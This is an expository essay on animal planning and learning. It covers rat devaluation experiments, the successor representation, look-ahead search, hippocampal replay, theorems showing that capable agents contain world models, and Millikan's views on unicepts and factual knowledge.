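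Psychologists call this incentive learning, and it applies to sickness too. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson found in 1991 that rats that had been sick once after eating a food might keep pressing a lever for it until they tasted it again. In the usual procedure, the rat eats the food and is sick several times, so it has plenty of chances to discover that it now dislikes the taste. A rat that eats pellets until it is full makes a similar discovery during the meal.

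A signal for food, or the food tray itself, can become more or less attractive as soon as a rat's needs change, so the rats are not simply failing to notice their hunger or thirst. Their pressing changes only later. A drive such as thirst can therefore influence one kind of behaviour directly and another only through a value that the rat has learned to give an outcome.

One reading is that the rat already wants whatever will relieve its thirst but may not know that the solution will, because it has drunk the solution only when hungry. A person could work this out from seeing that the solution is a liquid, but a rat may have to learn it by drinking the solution when thirsty. The other reading is that the rat has no general desire for whatever relieves thirst. It has one value for the solution when hungry and, after drinking it when thirsty, another value for it when thirsty. The lever-press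 experiments do not clearly distinguish these readings.

On either reading, a rat has to learn how much to want an outcome in a given state by experiencing the outcome in that state. After that, the state can call up the right value without another taste, so the rat can want food that it cannot perceive now. If a rat cannot use its present thirst to choose a familiar drink that it has never drunk when thirsty, it seems unlikely to work out what it will want when it is thirsty tomorrow. That needs separate evidence, though, because animals might provide for later needs in some other way.

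Recent work has extended this idea. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* describes incentive learning in mice and traces the updating of value to a region at the front of the brain. *On the origin of the reward function*, a review from December 2025, argues that although evolution makes food rewarding, learning plays a key part in when an animal will treat a particular food as desirable.

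### How to pass the test without looking ahead

A rat that passes a devaluation test uses some representation of the outcome, but it doesn't have to imagine pressing the lever and getting the food. We can see why by comparing two simple ways of storing what past actions have led to.

The simpler is to keep a cached value, a single number for how well an action has turned out. After each attempt, the animal adjusts it:

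new value = old value + α × (reward − old value),

where the learning rate α is between 0 and 1. If α is high, the animal adapts quickly but overreacts to luck. Seed and colleagues mention unpublished experiments in which monkeys with long training used rates close to the best possible ones, while people learned too fast until the researchers gave them a memory task to do at the same time.

A cached value doesn't record what the reward was or why it was good. Alex Kacelnik and colleagues found that starlings could prefer an option for reasons that no longer applied. The birds got food 15 seconds after pecking a blue key when they were hungry, and 10 seconds after pecking a red key when they were less hungry. Given a choice, they preferred the blue key. Their pecking showed they remembered both delays accurately, so the preference seems to have come from a value they attached to the key while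 learning about it.

The other method is the successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993. It stores which places or events tend to follow an action, and how often, separately from what each one is worth. The value of an action is then

V = Mw,

where M is a table of what follows what, and w is a list of what everything is worth now. To find the value of one action, the animal multiplies each entry in its row of M by the matching worth and adds the results.

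Suppose a rat at a junction can turn left through corridor 1 to food A, or right through corridor 2 to food B. After plenty of trips, M is:

| Starting from | Corridor 1 | Corridor 2 | Food A | Food B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right turn | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corridor 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Corridor 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the left turn led to food A only four times in five, its entry for food A would be 0.8. Distant events often get smaller entries as well, but that makes no difference here. Let the corridors be worth nothing in themselves, food A 10 and food B 6. Then

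V(left) = (1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 10) + (0 × 6) = 10,

and V(right) is 6. A rat with cached values would have the same two numbers, so both rats turn left.

Now food A makes the rats sick in their home cages, and its worth falls to 0. For the rat that uses V = Mw, the value of turning left falls to 0 at once, because the same entry in w applies wherever the rat meets food A. The value of turning right is still 6, so this rat turns right on the first trial. The other rat's cached value for turning left is still 10, because nothing in the home cage changed it. If the experimenter removes the food for the test and α is 0.1, each left turn lowers this value, to 9, then 8.1, 7.29, 6.56 and 5.90, so the rat turns left five times before it prefers the right.

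A rat using the successor representation therefore passes the devaluation test without imagining the journey. Edward Tolman and Henry Gleitman ran a similar test in 1949. They let rats find food at both ends of a maze, then put them directly into one end and shocked them there. Back at the start, most rats chose the other end. They could have done so using only a table of what usually followed each turn.

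Such a table could be said to represent the future already, because its entries give what to expect after turning left. But they can also be read as a record of what has followed left turns so far, like the paths in the network Millikan imagined. The row for the left turn does not record whether corridor 1 comes before or after food A, and it changes only when the rat learns something new. Using the table comes close to representing a result, but the rat does not work through the results one after another as it would in look-ahead.

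### Changing where the corridors lead

The shortcut has a drawback when a path changes, though not when a food's value changes. Suppose food A is still worth 10 and food B 6. The experimenter swaps the foods at the ends of the corridors, then puts the rat directly into each corridor, so it learns where each now leads without passing the junction. In its table, the row for corridor 1 changes to food B and the row for corridor 2 to food A.

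The rows for the left and right turns have not changed, because the rat has not made either turn since the exchange. At the junction, V = Mw still gives 10 for left and 6 for right, so the rat turns left and reaches food B. A rat that searched forwards would turn right, because it would trace the left turn through corridor 1 to food B, worth 6, and the right turn through corridor 2 to food A, worth 10.

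| Method | First choice after food A loses its value | First choice after the foods change places |
|---|---|---|
| Cached values | Left, wrong | Left, wrong |
| V = Mw | Right, correct | Left, wrong |
| Forward search | Right, correct | Right, correct |

Ida Momennejad and colleagues used this difference to test people in 2017. Participants learned two sequences of events, one ending in a larger reward than the other. The researchers then changed either the rewards at the ends or which end each sequence led to, and showed participants only the later parts. Both changes should have made participants switch their preferred starting point, but they switched more often when the rewards had changed. They seem to have used both a table like M and forward search. With only the table, changing the paths should have had no effect, and with only forward search, the two changes should have been equally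 easy to adjust to.

Ari Kahn and Nathaniel Daw reached a similar conclusion in 2025 with a task in which people learned and chose repeatedly. The mixture varied from person to person, and people relied less on the successor representation when what came next was harder to predict. This makes sense because a stored summary is less useful when it is likely to be out of date.

In 2022, William de Cothi and colleagues compared how rats and people reached a hidden goal while the obstacles in the way kept changing. They also compared these routes with those of simulated animals that used different methods. Rats and people were both most like the simulations that used a successor representation, although people also shared some features with those that searched forwards. This is a less direct test than exchanging the foods, because many differences between the simulations could affect how closely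 their routes matched.

Earlier research often accidentally grouped the successor representation with planning. Psychologists distinguish model-free learning, which uses cached values, from model-based learning, which uses knowledge of what leads to what. In a common test, a person's first choice usually leads to one of two second stages, but sometimes to the other, and the rewards at the second stage slowly change. De Wit and colleagues report that people who scored as more model-based also adjusted better to devaluation, while model-free scores did not predict this adjustment. But the chances of reaching each second stage from a given first choice usually stay the same in this task, so someone who used the successor representation (V = Mw) could score as model-based without searching forwards.

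A rat might also correct its table before it returned to the junction. In computer models that Evan Russek and colleagues published in 2017, an animal replays remembered steps while doing something else and uses them to update what it expects to follow each step. If the rat recalled turning left into corridor 1 and then recalled its recent visit to food B, it could change the row for the left turn. It would then choose correctly at the junction without searching there.

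Millikan's imagined network would pass both tests too. Suppose each food sends out a signal as strong as its current worth, and the signal keeps 90 percent of its strength at every link. After the foods change places, food B's signal reaches the left turn through corridor 1 with a strength of 6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 4.86, and food A's signal reaches the right turn through corridor 2 with a strength of 8.1, so the animal turns right. The signal spreads back from the food to the junction, whereas looking ahead would mean following each turn from the junction to its result.

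## Trying out actions before taking them

An animal that looks ahead starts from its present situation and represents what its possible actions would lead to. The woman who wants food from her locked kitchen can do this without getting out of bed. She represents her situation, picks an action and represents its result. She then treats that result as her situation and picks another action, and so on for several steps. If the sequence ends with her in the kitchen, she has a plan; otherwise, she changes something and tries again.

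Suppose she considers only five actions: walking to her coat, taking the key, walking towards the kitchen, unlocking the door and opening it. She needs six steps, because she has to walk towards the kitchen twice, once as far as the locked door and later through it. With five choices at each step, the number of possible sequences is

5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 15,625,

and only one of them gets her to the food. At one sequence a second, she would need more than four hours to go through them all. If the task took a seventh step, she would need nearly 22. Millikan writes that searching in one's head is quicker and safer than searching outdoors. It is certainly safer, but it is quicker only if the animal can avoid most of this work.

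Each result in a sequence is also a prediction that may be wrong. If each has a 90 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all six are right is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. A mouse following a chain of affordances can also fail at any step, but it sees where it is before taking the next one. The woman can do the same once she is up, and change her plan if the key isn't in the coat.

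### Searching less

Most of the 15,625 sequences are pointless, such as trying to unlock the door six times from bed. Many others lead to the same situation by different routes. The example contains only ten situations. The woman can be in bed, in the kitchen, at the coat or the door without the key, or at either place with the key while the door is locked, unlocked or open. If she remembers which situations she has already considered, she only has to try five actions from each of the nine that are not her goal, for a total of 45 results.

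Subgoals also reduce the number of sequences she has to consider. If she first looks for a way to get the key, then for a way to unlock the door, and then for a way into the kitchen, each part takes two steps. That makes 25 sequences for each part and 75 altogether. But she has to choose subgoals that help her reach the goal. Going to the kitchen door without the key, for example, looks like progress but doesn't get her in.

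She can also work back from the goal. To get into the kitchen she has to open the door, to open it she has to unlock it, and to unlock it she needs the key, which is in her coat. At each point only one action would produce what she needs, so she hardly has to search. If five different actions could lead into every situation, working back would take as much searching as working forwards. Searching from both ends until the sequences met in the middle would still mean trying only 125 + 125 = 250 sequences.

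Working back from a goal resembles Millikan's description of practical reasoning. According to Springle, Millikan thinks such reasoning is like looking for a proof. A person begins with something they would like to do or to have done and tries to construct a way to it, largely by trial and error, and has a proof only if the search succeeds. Philosophers since Aristotle have often presented practical reasoning as a kind of proof in itself, in which a desire and some facts lead to an action. An animal must also represent its goal state before it can work back from it, so a hunger signal alone would not be enough.

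The method that takes the least effort is to stop planning early. An animal can often do this because, on Millikan's account of affordances, perception can guide it as soon as it reaches a position from which it knows how to act. The woman only has to work out that she needs the key and where it is. Once she has it in her hand, the sight of the stairs, the door and the lock will guide her through the rest, as it does on any other night. She has planned two of the six steps, and an onlooker could not tell how far ahead she had thought.

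People do not seem to search systematically. Hills and Butterfill (2015), in *From foraging to autonoetic consciousness*, describe a task in which people make four-letter words from the letters RNTPOE. In a typical series, such as ROPE, ROTE, NOTE, RENT, PENT, most words differ from the last by one letter, with an occasional bigger jump. Animals that look for food in patches do something similar, searching near where they last found some and moving on when they stop finding it. People who had just searched for clustered resources in a simulated space went on to search sets of letters as if they contained more words. Hills and Butterfill take this as one sign that searching in the head evolved from searching for food. The result shows that people can carry a way of searching from one task to another, but that could be true whatever the evolutionary history.

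### Keeping imagined results separate

Look-ahead also requires the animal to keep what it imagines separate from what has happened. Hills and Butterfill first consider a simple mechanism in which the animal holds back its movements and memory supplies what it would perceive if it moved. Each remembered result prompts another possible action, and so on. But the rest of the animal would respond to these imagined results as it does to real ones. After imagining a meal, the animal would register the food as gone and itself as somewhere else.

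Hills and Butterfill therefore add three processes: the animal sets apart a copy of its current state, runs the imagined actions on the copy, and then keeps only some of the results. For example, it should keep what it worked out about where food is likely to be, but not the belief that it has eaten the food. They conclude that an animal that looks ahead must distinguish its actual point of view from the ones it imagines, and they call this a primitive form of self.

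It is hard to dispute that some such separation is needed, but less clear that it amounts to a self. A chess program keeps the actual position separate from the thousands it is considering, and it uses only the actual one to decide which moves are legal now, but few people would say this gives it a primitive self. An animal that never looks ahead still has to keep its goal separate from what it perceives, but it doesn't have to keep track of a series of imagined situations.

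### Looking over the scene

Looking ahead takes less memory when everything involved is in view. In "Styles of Rationality", Millikan describes a squirrel that wants to reach a bird feeder and looks it over from different places before leaping. She suggests that the squirrel is doing its trial and error in perception, but offers the example only as soft, intuitive evidence.

The squirrel might also simply be moving about until it perceives something to jump to, which would look as though it were considering its options. Moving helps an animal judge distances, because nearby things shift more against the background than distant things do, and it can also bring the squirrel within jumping range of the feeder. Better evidence that it considers its options would be a squirrel that looked from one place and then went straight to a launching point it had never used, especially if it had to lose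 sight of the feeder on the way.

In 1997, Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson tested how jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* choose a route to prey. *Portia* hunts other spiders and often approaches them by long detours. From a raised starting point, each spider could see its prey and two routes, only one of which led to the prey. To take either route, it first had to climb down to where it could no longer see the prey. The spiders chose the route that led to the prey more often than expected by chance.

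So the spider must have learned something from above that still guided it below, but it could have done this without imagining itself walking. In 1999 Tarsitano and Richard Andrew found that spiders of a related species, looking at such routes beforehand, came to look more along a complete route than along one with a gap. They could do this by a simple rule, in which the spider's gaze follows a continuous surface away from the prey and turns back whenever the surface ends. The spider would then spend more time looking at the complete route, and would only have to remember where that route starts and head for it.

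This might be look-ahead, since the spider finds out which route works before it sets off, and tracing a walkway with its eyes might count as representing where a walk along it would end. Alternatively, its eyes may just be following what is there, and the spider may store only a place to go next. In that case it is present-bound, although it solves a problem that would seem to call for a plan. Millikan's phrase "trial and error in perception" fits both descriptions. A task could distinguish them if it required the spider to foresee a change in the scene, for instance that stepping on one walkway would tip it and open a gap farther along, because following edges would not reveal that.

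### Bob and Toby

Suddendorf, Redshaw and Bulley, in *Instinct vs. Insight*, describe two tests on a pair of bottlenose dolphins, Bob and Toby, at Disney World in Florida. The dolphins learned to pick up weighted rings with their beaks and drop four of them into a container to get a fish. When the experimenters spread the rings within 20 feet of the container, the dolphins fetched them one at a time. After several dozen trials, the experimenters moved the rings up to nearly 150 feet away, and the dolphins gradually began to carry several at once.

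If they foresaw the extra swimming, they were planning at least a little, and Suddendorf and colleagues think they were. But the change was gradual, as it would be if they had learned from the results. A dolphin that happened to pick up a second weight would get its fish sooner and with less effort, and this could strengthen the habit of picking up another weight before turning back. The dolphins did not reliably bring the right number either. They carried two, three or even five, although a fifth weight was no use for that fish. (An extra weight may have cost them very little, so this doesn't show much.)

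In the other test, a dolphin had to drop one weight into a box and then poke a stick inside. A door shut about fifteen seconds after the weight fell. Bob and Toby quickly learned to do this when the stick was close by. Then the experimenters put the stick more than 80 feet away. The dolphins dropped the weight and rushed off for the stick, but the door kept shutting before they got back. They never fetched the stick first, and eventually they gave up.

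Their first attempt was reasonable. To make the round trip and pick up the stick in time, they had to average about 11 feet a second, and a dolphin can swim faster than that over a short distance. Surprisingly, repeated failure did not lead them to change the order. The size of the search cannot explain this, because there were only two orders to compare. They might have been unable to represent how long the door would stay open, or they may have been able to look ahead but unable to break a routine that had always begun with the weight. A failure of this kind shows that an animal did not use look-ahead in that situation, but it is weaker evidence that the animal never does.

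The weights and the stick may not all have been in view from the box, though the dolphins had recent experience of every object involved. Their task therefore does not fit neatly into Millikan's division between what an animal perceives and what lies beyond. The stick problem also differs from the spider's because the right solution depends on what an action would cause, not just on how things are connected.

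### Sweeps and replay in rats

Rats that come to a fork in a maze often stop and look one way, then the other. Psychologists call this vicarious trial and error. Muenzinger and Fletcher described it in 1938. Rats that did more of it tended to perform better afterwards. The behavior looks like deliberation, though a rat might also hesitate because two learned responses are about equally strong.

Researchers can test these ideas by recording from the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory and navigation. Many of its cells are active mainly when the rat is in one particular place. By checking which cells are active, researchers can estimate which place the hippocampus represents, and it isn't always where the rat is.

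Adam Johnson and David Redish reported in 2007 that when rats paused at a choice point, this activity swept ahead of them, first down one arm of the maze and then down the other. According to Hills and Butterfill, the sweeps followed one route at a time. They were most frequent when a rat had little experience of a choice and became rarer as it came to favour one side. In related recordings, brain areas concerned with reward were active at the end of a sweep, as one would expect if the rat were trying out each arm and registering what it was worth. Tolman and Gleitman's rats might have used sweeps to look ahead to the end box where they had been shocked, although a successor representation would have been enough to make them avoid it.

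In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster found something closer to a plan in rats searching for food in an open arena with many identical wells. Each rat had one "home" well for the day, and it alternated between going there and looking for food elsewhere. Before a rat set off for home, cells in its hippocampus often fired in a sequence that traced a path from where it was to that well, and the rat tended to follow a similar path. Some of these paths combined places in new ways, so they were not simply replays of earlier trips.

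Sweeps and replay are different, although both can represent places ahead of the animal. Sweeps happen several times a second, mostly while a rat is moving or looking about, whereas replay comes in brief bursts, mostly when the rat is resting or has stopped, and also during sleep. Pfeiffer and Foster's paths were replay. Hills and Butterfill mention replayed sequences covering more than ten metres, and an experiment in which interrupting replay made rats worse at learning their way around.

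Anna Gillespie and colleagues (2021) questioned whether replay helps a rat choose where to go next. They used a maze with several arms, only one of which provided food at any time. After a number of visits, the food moved to another arm without warning. The rats had good reason to consider their options before each trip, and replay was common then, but it did not match where they went next. It tended to represent places where they had found food and places they had not visited recently. The researchers concluded that replay helps store memories and does not directly guide the next choice.

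If so, a rat could benefit from replay and still be present-bound. Replay would keep its record of the maze up to date, including parts it had not seen for a while, and the rat would consult the record when it reached a fork. The model by Russek and colleagues also used replay this way. However, the rats in the two experiments faced different problems. Pfeiffer and Foster's rats knew where they were going and needed a path across open ground, whereas Gillespie's rats had fixed paths and had to choose one. Replay might help a rat find a path to a chosen goal without helping it choose the goal.

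Abraham Vollan and colleagues (2025) raised a different problem for interpreting sweeps as a rat considering its options. In freely moving rats, sweeps pointed alternately to the left and right of the rat's path, whatever its goal was. They continued in open spaces with no fork, reached into places the rat had never visited and could not get to, and occurred during sleep. At a fork with one arm on each side, this alternation would look like considering the left arm and then the right.

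The sweeps could still help a rat choose. Someone who looks both ways before crossing a road may do it from habit, but she still uses what she sees. Similarly, a rat's brain might sample its surroundings automatically, and the results might affect its choice only when it has one to make. The reward activity at the end of some sweeps fits this idea. But after Vollan's results, a sweep down each arm is no longer good evidence by itself that a rat is comparing the arms. A more convincing experiment would change what a sweep represented and test whether the rat then chose differently, as researchers did when they turned walking flies by moving the bump of activity that represented their goal direction.

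Even on the most generous reading, the rats are only looking ahead along routes. The end of a maze arm may be out of sight, so this would go beyond the scene they perceive and count as thought-based planning in a small way. It would not show that a rat could work out that it needed a key. It also would not meet Millikan's standard for trial and error beyond perception, which requires an animal to recognise when two of its representations contradict each other. A sweep to the left and a sweep to the right don't contradict each other, because they represent two places that both exist.

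### Does reaching distant goals take a model of the world?

An animal can look ahead only if it has something that predicts the results of its actions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an animal can reach distant goals without such a predictor. He said that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from a continual loop of perceiving and acting. The present-bound animal largely works this way, though it has memories and represented goals that Brooks would have done without.

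Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem that limits how far this can go. A world model here is an estimate of the probability that each action, taken in each situation, will lead to each possible next situation. The successor representation is not such a model, because it combines the separate steps. The theorem applies to a world with a finite number of situations, at least two actions and fixed probabilities, where any situation can be reached from any other. The agent always sees exactly which situation it is in, and it always chooses the same action given the same goal and history.

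A goal in the theorem can have several parts that the agent has to achieve in order, such as reaching the wall, then the cupboard, then the oats. The number of parts is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives, so that either of two sequences will do. Let n be the greatest depth the agent can handle, and let δ be its failure rate. This means that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that a certain action has a certain result, then an observer who knows only what the agent would do for each goal can work out an estimate of P whose error is at most

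√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose that pushing a cupboard door opens it with probability 0.8, and that the agent's failure rate is 0.1. If the agent can handle goals of depth 11, its choices give an estimate of the door's probability of opening that is within about 0.19 of the truth. At depth 101, the estimate is within 0.06. The better the agent is at long sequences, the more accurately its choices reveal how the world works. The estimate can still miss very rare results, because its error may be larger than their probability.

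In the proof, the agent chooses which side of a bet to take. For example, a mouse might go left to commit itself to the goal that the door will open at most seven times in its next ten pushes, or right to commit itself to the goal that it will open more than seven times. If each push has a 0.8 probability of opening the door, the chance of more than seven openings is about 68 percent, so a capable mouse goes right. If the dividing line is eight, the chance of at most eight openings is about 62 percent, so it goes left. An observer who sees the mouse change sides between seven and eight can conclude, without trying the door, that it opens roughly eight times in ten.

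Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version on artificial agents in a randomly generated world with 20 situations and five actions. The agents didn't meet the theorem's assumptions, since each failed completely at some goals, but their choices still revealed the world's probabilities fairly accurately on average. The errors shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about what happens immediately after their next action, which Richens and colleagues call myopic. They proved that even a perfect myopic agent's choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities, because one can construct such an agent that makes the best choice whatever the probabilities are.

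A present-bound animal need not be myopic in this sense. An ant can head for a nest hundreds of metres away, and a mouse following the wall may reach the oats many steps later. Most such animals fall outside the theorem for a different reason: they can reach only a few kinds of goal. The proof requires an agent that also does well when given new and peculiar goals, like the bets about the cupboard door. Desert ants, for example, are very good at getting home but not at learning a new starting point for the trip.

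Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, relaxes several of the assumptions. The agent may sometimes choose at random, as long as its failure rate is below one half, although its choices then give a less accurate estimate. For agents that don't choose at random, goals with only two alternatives are enough. The result also holds when the agent cannot tell exactly which situation it is in, which sounds more like an animal's life, and even when it cannot distinguish any situations at all. In that last case, the agent only has to make the right bet with its first action and then move at random, and it may reach its goal without knowing it.

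This odd case depends on two features that real animals lack. First, there is no penalty for taking a long time, whereas an animal that wandered at random until its goal came about would usually starve. Second, the goals concern the actual state of the world. Cifuentes points out that if they concerned only what the agent observes, a perfect agent would not need to know about the world beyond its observations. For instance, a beaver whose goal was quiet would need to know what stops the noise, but nothing about leaks.

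### Containing a model and consulting one

Richens and colleagues prove that a capable agent's pattern of choices encodes a model. Their paper's title could suggest that every such agent thinks ahead, but they say the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else. Suppose a woman has a list by her front door of when to leave for every train. Someone who knew how long her walk took could reconstruct the railway timetable from the list. But when she reads "leave at 8.10", she isn't consulting a timetable and doesn't have to imagine the train.

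An agent could in principle have a list like this with an action for every combination of situation and goal. It would satisfy the theorem without ever looking ahead. It also wouldn't need a representation of what its actions lead to, meaning an inner state whose function is to correspond to those facts. The facts would instead be spread over thousands of separate instructions.

According to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth (the exponent itself grows exponentially). No brain could store a separate response for each. An animal that coped with a large, open-ended range of goals would therefore almost certainly have to work out some of its actions when it needed them, and using a model is an efficient way to do that. This is a reason to expect look-ahead in such an animal, but it rests on storage limits and isn't part of the theorem. The animal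 might also use a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

Richens and colleagues suggest that simple navigation tasks might have been enough to lead animals to evolve abilities such as planning, if a failed attempt could be fatal and the animal had to succeed without practice. The animal would then need a world model, which could later support other abilities. Other researchers have proposed uncertain food supplies or complicated social lives as the cause. But the navigation explanation assumes that the animal has to succeed at a wide variety of tasks. If Millikan is right that instinct settles which goals an animal has, most species face the same few tasks in every generation, such as stocking a burrow for some wasps, and natural selection can provide for each task separately.

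## What human thinking adds

Suppose the woman gets out of bed, finds that the key isn't in her coat, and remembers the previous owner of the house telling her that a hatch behind the pantry shelves opens into the kitchen. This was no use to her when she heard it, but now it gives her a way in. Searching harder among her five original actions would not have helped, because without the key all 15,625 six-step sequences fail. Remembering the hatch adds two actions, walking to the pantry and climbing through the hatch. One of the 49 two-step sequences she can make from the seven actions gets her to the food.

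Millikan thinks that collecting facts of this kind separates people from other animals. In *What's inside a thinking animal?*, she writes that she is less impressed by differences in practical reasoning. People think further ahead and try more new things, but she suspects that this is a difference of degree, though a very large one. The difference in kind is in what people can know about. Look-ahead can only use what the animal can represent, so an animal that knows only about things it already has a use for has fewer possibilities to search.

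### Recognising the same thing again

An animal can build up knowledge of something only if it can recognize that thing when it meets it again. Millikan's example is a dog, Rover, who lives with someone called Bret. Rover recognizes Bret from the front or the back, near or far, by voice through a wall, and by smell. What reaches his senses differs each time, yet he treats it all as information about one person. Millikan calls this ability a unicept, from "uni" for one and the Latin for taking or holding. An animal can have this ability and still sometimes fail to recognize something.

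Philosophers usually think of a concept as something many people share, with a definition or standard example that fixes what it applies to. In *Unicepts*, Millikan (2025) argues that a unicept belongs to one individual and is about whatever it has been collecting information about. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, wrote about clouds and the colour red, and Millikan concludes that Keller thought about the same things as other people in quite different ways. A unicept can mistakenly merge two things, as when people did not yet distinguish weight from mass. Someone can also have two unicepts of one thing without realising it, as with the morning star and the evening star.

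Rover discovers such mistakes by acting. A cat may run up a tree or turn and scratch him, while a rabbit may dive into the brush. If he has learned to handle both, he is probably telling them apart. The same test can also take place over many generations through natural selection. Millikan calls unicepts that pass this test practical unicepts. An animal can have them only for things that it or its ancestors had to take into account when acting.

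People also have what Millikan calls theoretical unicepts, which they can test without putting them to practical use. Nobody can now test their idea of Napoleon by dealing with him, but people still try to find out what he did after Elba. They test such ideas by checking whether different ways of finding out agree. Someone who judges a table to be square can look at it from another side, feel its corners and measure its diagonals. If each side is 100 cm but one diagonal is 150 cm and the other 132 cm, the table isn't square. If alcohol, mercury and gas thermometers all give the same melting point for a substance, that is evidence that it is the same substance each time and that temperature is a real quantity.

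### Negation and contradiction

Two findings can contradict each other only in a system that can express disagreement. The honeybee's dance cannot, because every change to it produces a dance about nectar somewhere else. A second bee that dances for the opposite direction does not contradict the first, because there may be nectar in both places. A bee that does not dance may not have visited the place the first bee indicated. Other bees find out that a dance is wrong by making the trip.

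According to Millikan, human thought attaches a predicate to a subject, and a thinker can negate the predicate. For example, a woman believes that her key is in her coat, then remembers putting it in her dressing gown after using it that morning. A key can't be in two places, so if it is in the dressing gown, it is not in the coat, and one of her beliefs must be wrong. She knows this before going anywhere, and she can look for the faulty belief or check the nearer pocket first.

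Some animals may be able to detect conflicts without anything like negation. If Rover hears Bret's voice but smells a stranger, he may well hesitate before running up to greet him. The philosopher Susan Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, describes another such check in the control of movement. Because feedback is slow, a control system can predict it, act on the prediction, and adjust how it predicts when the real feedback differs. Hurley regards these errors as local glitches rather than mistakes by the whole animal, but the fact that the system detects them shows that it can find an error without representing that something is not the case.

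Negation is more general than these checks. Rover's senses can conflict about someone who is there, but a person can deny anything they can assert, including claims about Napoleon. This supports a weaker version of Millikan's claim, in which animals can already do a kind of checking with what they perceive, and negation extends it to absent and useless things.

Even people don't always look for contradictions, and whether they do depends on what the problem is about. In a well-known experiment by Peter Wason, participants see four cards marked D, F, 3 and 7, and have to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. They should turn over the D and the 7, because only a D without a 3 would contradict the rule. Hurley reports that 90 to 95 percent choose the D alone or the D and the 3, even if they have studied logic. People do much better when the rule is that anyone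 who takes a benefit must meet a requirement, perhaps because they are good at catching cheats.

### Do Millikan's two accounts of animals conflict?

In the 2014 paper, higher animals pursue represented goals much as people do. In her 2025 post, Millikan attributes much less to mice. Only past experience and perceived affordances seem to guide them, and they learn how to do things without learning any facts. The difference between mice and higher animals doesn't fully explain the contrast between the two accounts, because she goes on to suggest that all animal knowledge might be knowing how.

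The two accounts need not conflict over goals. A mouse's representation of being at the oats directs the mouse rather than describing its surroundings, so the mouse can have it without knowing any facts. The later post doesn't discuss represented goals. Its claim that mice are guided "only" by experience and affordances contrasts these with factual knowledge.

Millikan's claims about information are harder to reconcile. In the 2014 paper, Rover accumulates knowledge of Bret and possibly uses it in inferences. Her honeybee has a map, and it seems odd to deny that a bee with a record of where an oak stands relative to the hive has learned a fact. Millikan could reply that the map is just part of knowing how to get home, but then knowing how includes much of what other people would call factual knowledge. The remaining contrast, which both accounts contain, is between information that serves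 uses an animal already has and information that doesn't.

### Learning a maze for nothing

In her commentary on the post, Springle objects that animals also investigate things they only might need. A mouse in a new house may find the holes before there is any sign of a cat. Millikan had already allowed for exploration, which she explains by the species' typical needs. Holes have been useful to mice for a very long time, so a hole's location is not what she calls a "dead fact", a fact not yet known to have any practical use.

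Latent learning, which shows in behaviour only later, is a stronger test. In 1930 Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 T-shaped junctions. One group found food at the end from the first day and gradually got faster. A second group never found any and improved little. A third group found none until the eleventh day. By the twelfth day, according to *Latent learning of a maze*, the third group was doing as well as the first.

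These rats had learned something about the maze before it got them any food. What they learned may still have been of some use to them, since *Tell me why*, an article about memory, points out that getting out of the maze was itself a small reward. They were also hungry throughout, and finding its way around is important to any rat. The experiment is a problem for the idea that animals learn only what brings them a reward at the time, but it is consistent with Millikan's explanation of exploration.

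What rats learn also depends on how they explore. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) describes an experiment by Karn and Munn in which one group's unrewarded visits to a maze always ended where food would later be. Another group spent as long in the maze, but the experimenters took the rats out from wherever they were. Both groups later learned faster than rats with no experience of the maze, and the first group learned fastest. In an experiment by Sutherland and Linggard, rats had to swim to a hidden platform. Rats that already knew the platform in a different position were slower at first than rats new to the pool, but quickly overtook them after finding the right place.

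Menezes and colleagues reproduced the main pattern with a simulated animal that used a successor representation, a stored table of what tends to follow what. The animal explored for 50 trials without reward, then had 50 trials with one. Because the table reflects how the animal moves, exploration that led to the future goal helped more than wandering did. In the simulations where trials ended at a fixed place, the animal also replayed staying there, to imitate a rat's confinement in the goal box, and this may account for some of the advantage. A rat could therefore show latent learning without storing neutral facts about the maze.

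Tolman explained latent learning by a map in the rat's head, but later work has cast doubt on some of his other evidence for such maps. In his sunburst maze, rats that had learned a roundabout route to food had to choose among paths fanning out in many directions, and many reportedly took one that pointed towards the food. In *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, Duvelle and Grieves found that this result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence that the animals take shortcuts.

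Aaron Blaisdell's rats are a harder case for Millikan than Tolman's, because they learned to connect a light with a tone, and a rat needs neither. If one replied that noticing what follows what has always been useful to rats, a curious person could say the same about noticing how things work, and the difference between dead facts and useful ones would become a matter of degree. Rats plainly collect far fewer facts than humans do, but to defend a difference in kind, Millikan would have to say in advance which facts a rat cannot learn.

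### Nim, and whether language came first

Herbert Terrace spent three years trying to teach sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. He first claimed success, then changed his mind after reviewing his own films and those of other researchers. In a 2019 book, which Millikan quotes, he concludes that chimpanzees sign only to demand rewards, never just to inform anyone of a fact. The psychologist Merlin Donald had similarly written in a 1991 summary of earlier research that apes sign only when both the thing that prompts the sign and the reward are present or very close.

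Terrace explains this by saying that people are cooperative and like to share information. Millikan suggests a deeper explanation, that chimpanzees have no purely factual thoughts to share. The films don't show which explanation is right. Nim might have known that his teacher had gone out but had no interest in mentioning it. He had also been rewarded for learning his signs, which could itself have taught him to sign for rewards. To support Millikan's explanation, researchers would need evidence of what chimpanzees know when they have nothing to gain, but most experiments use a reward to find out what an animal knows.

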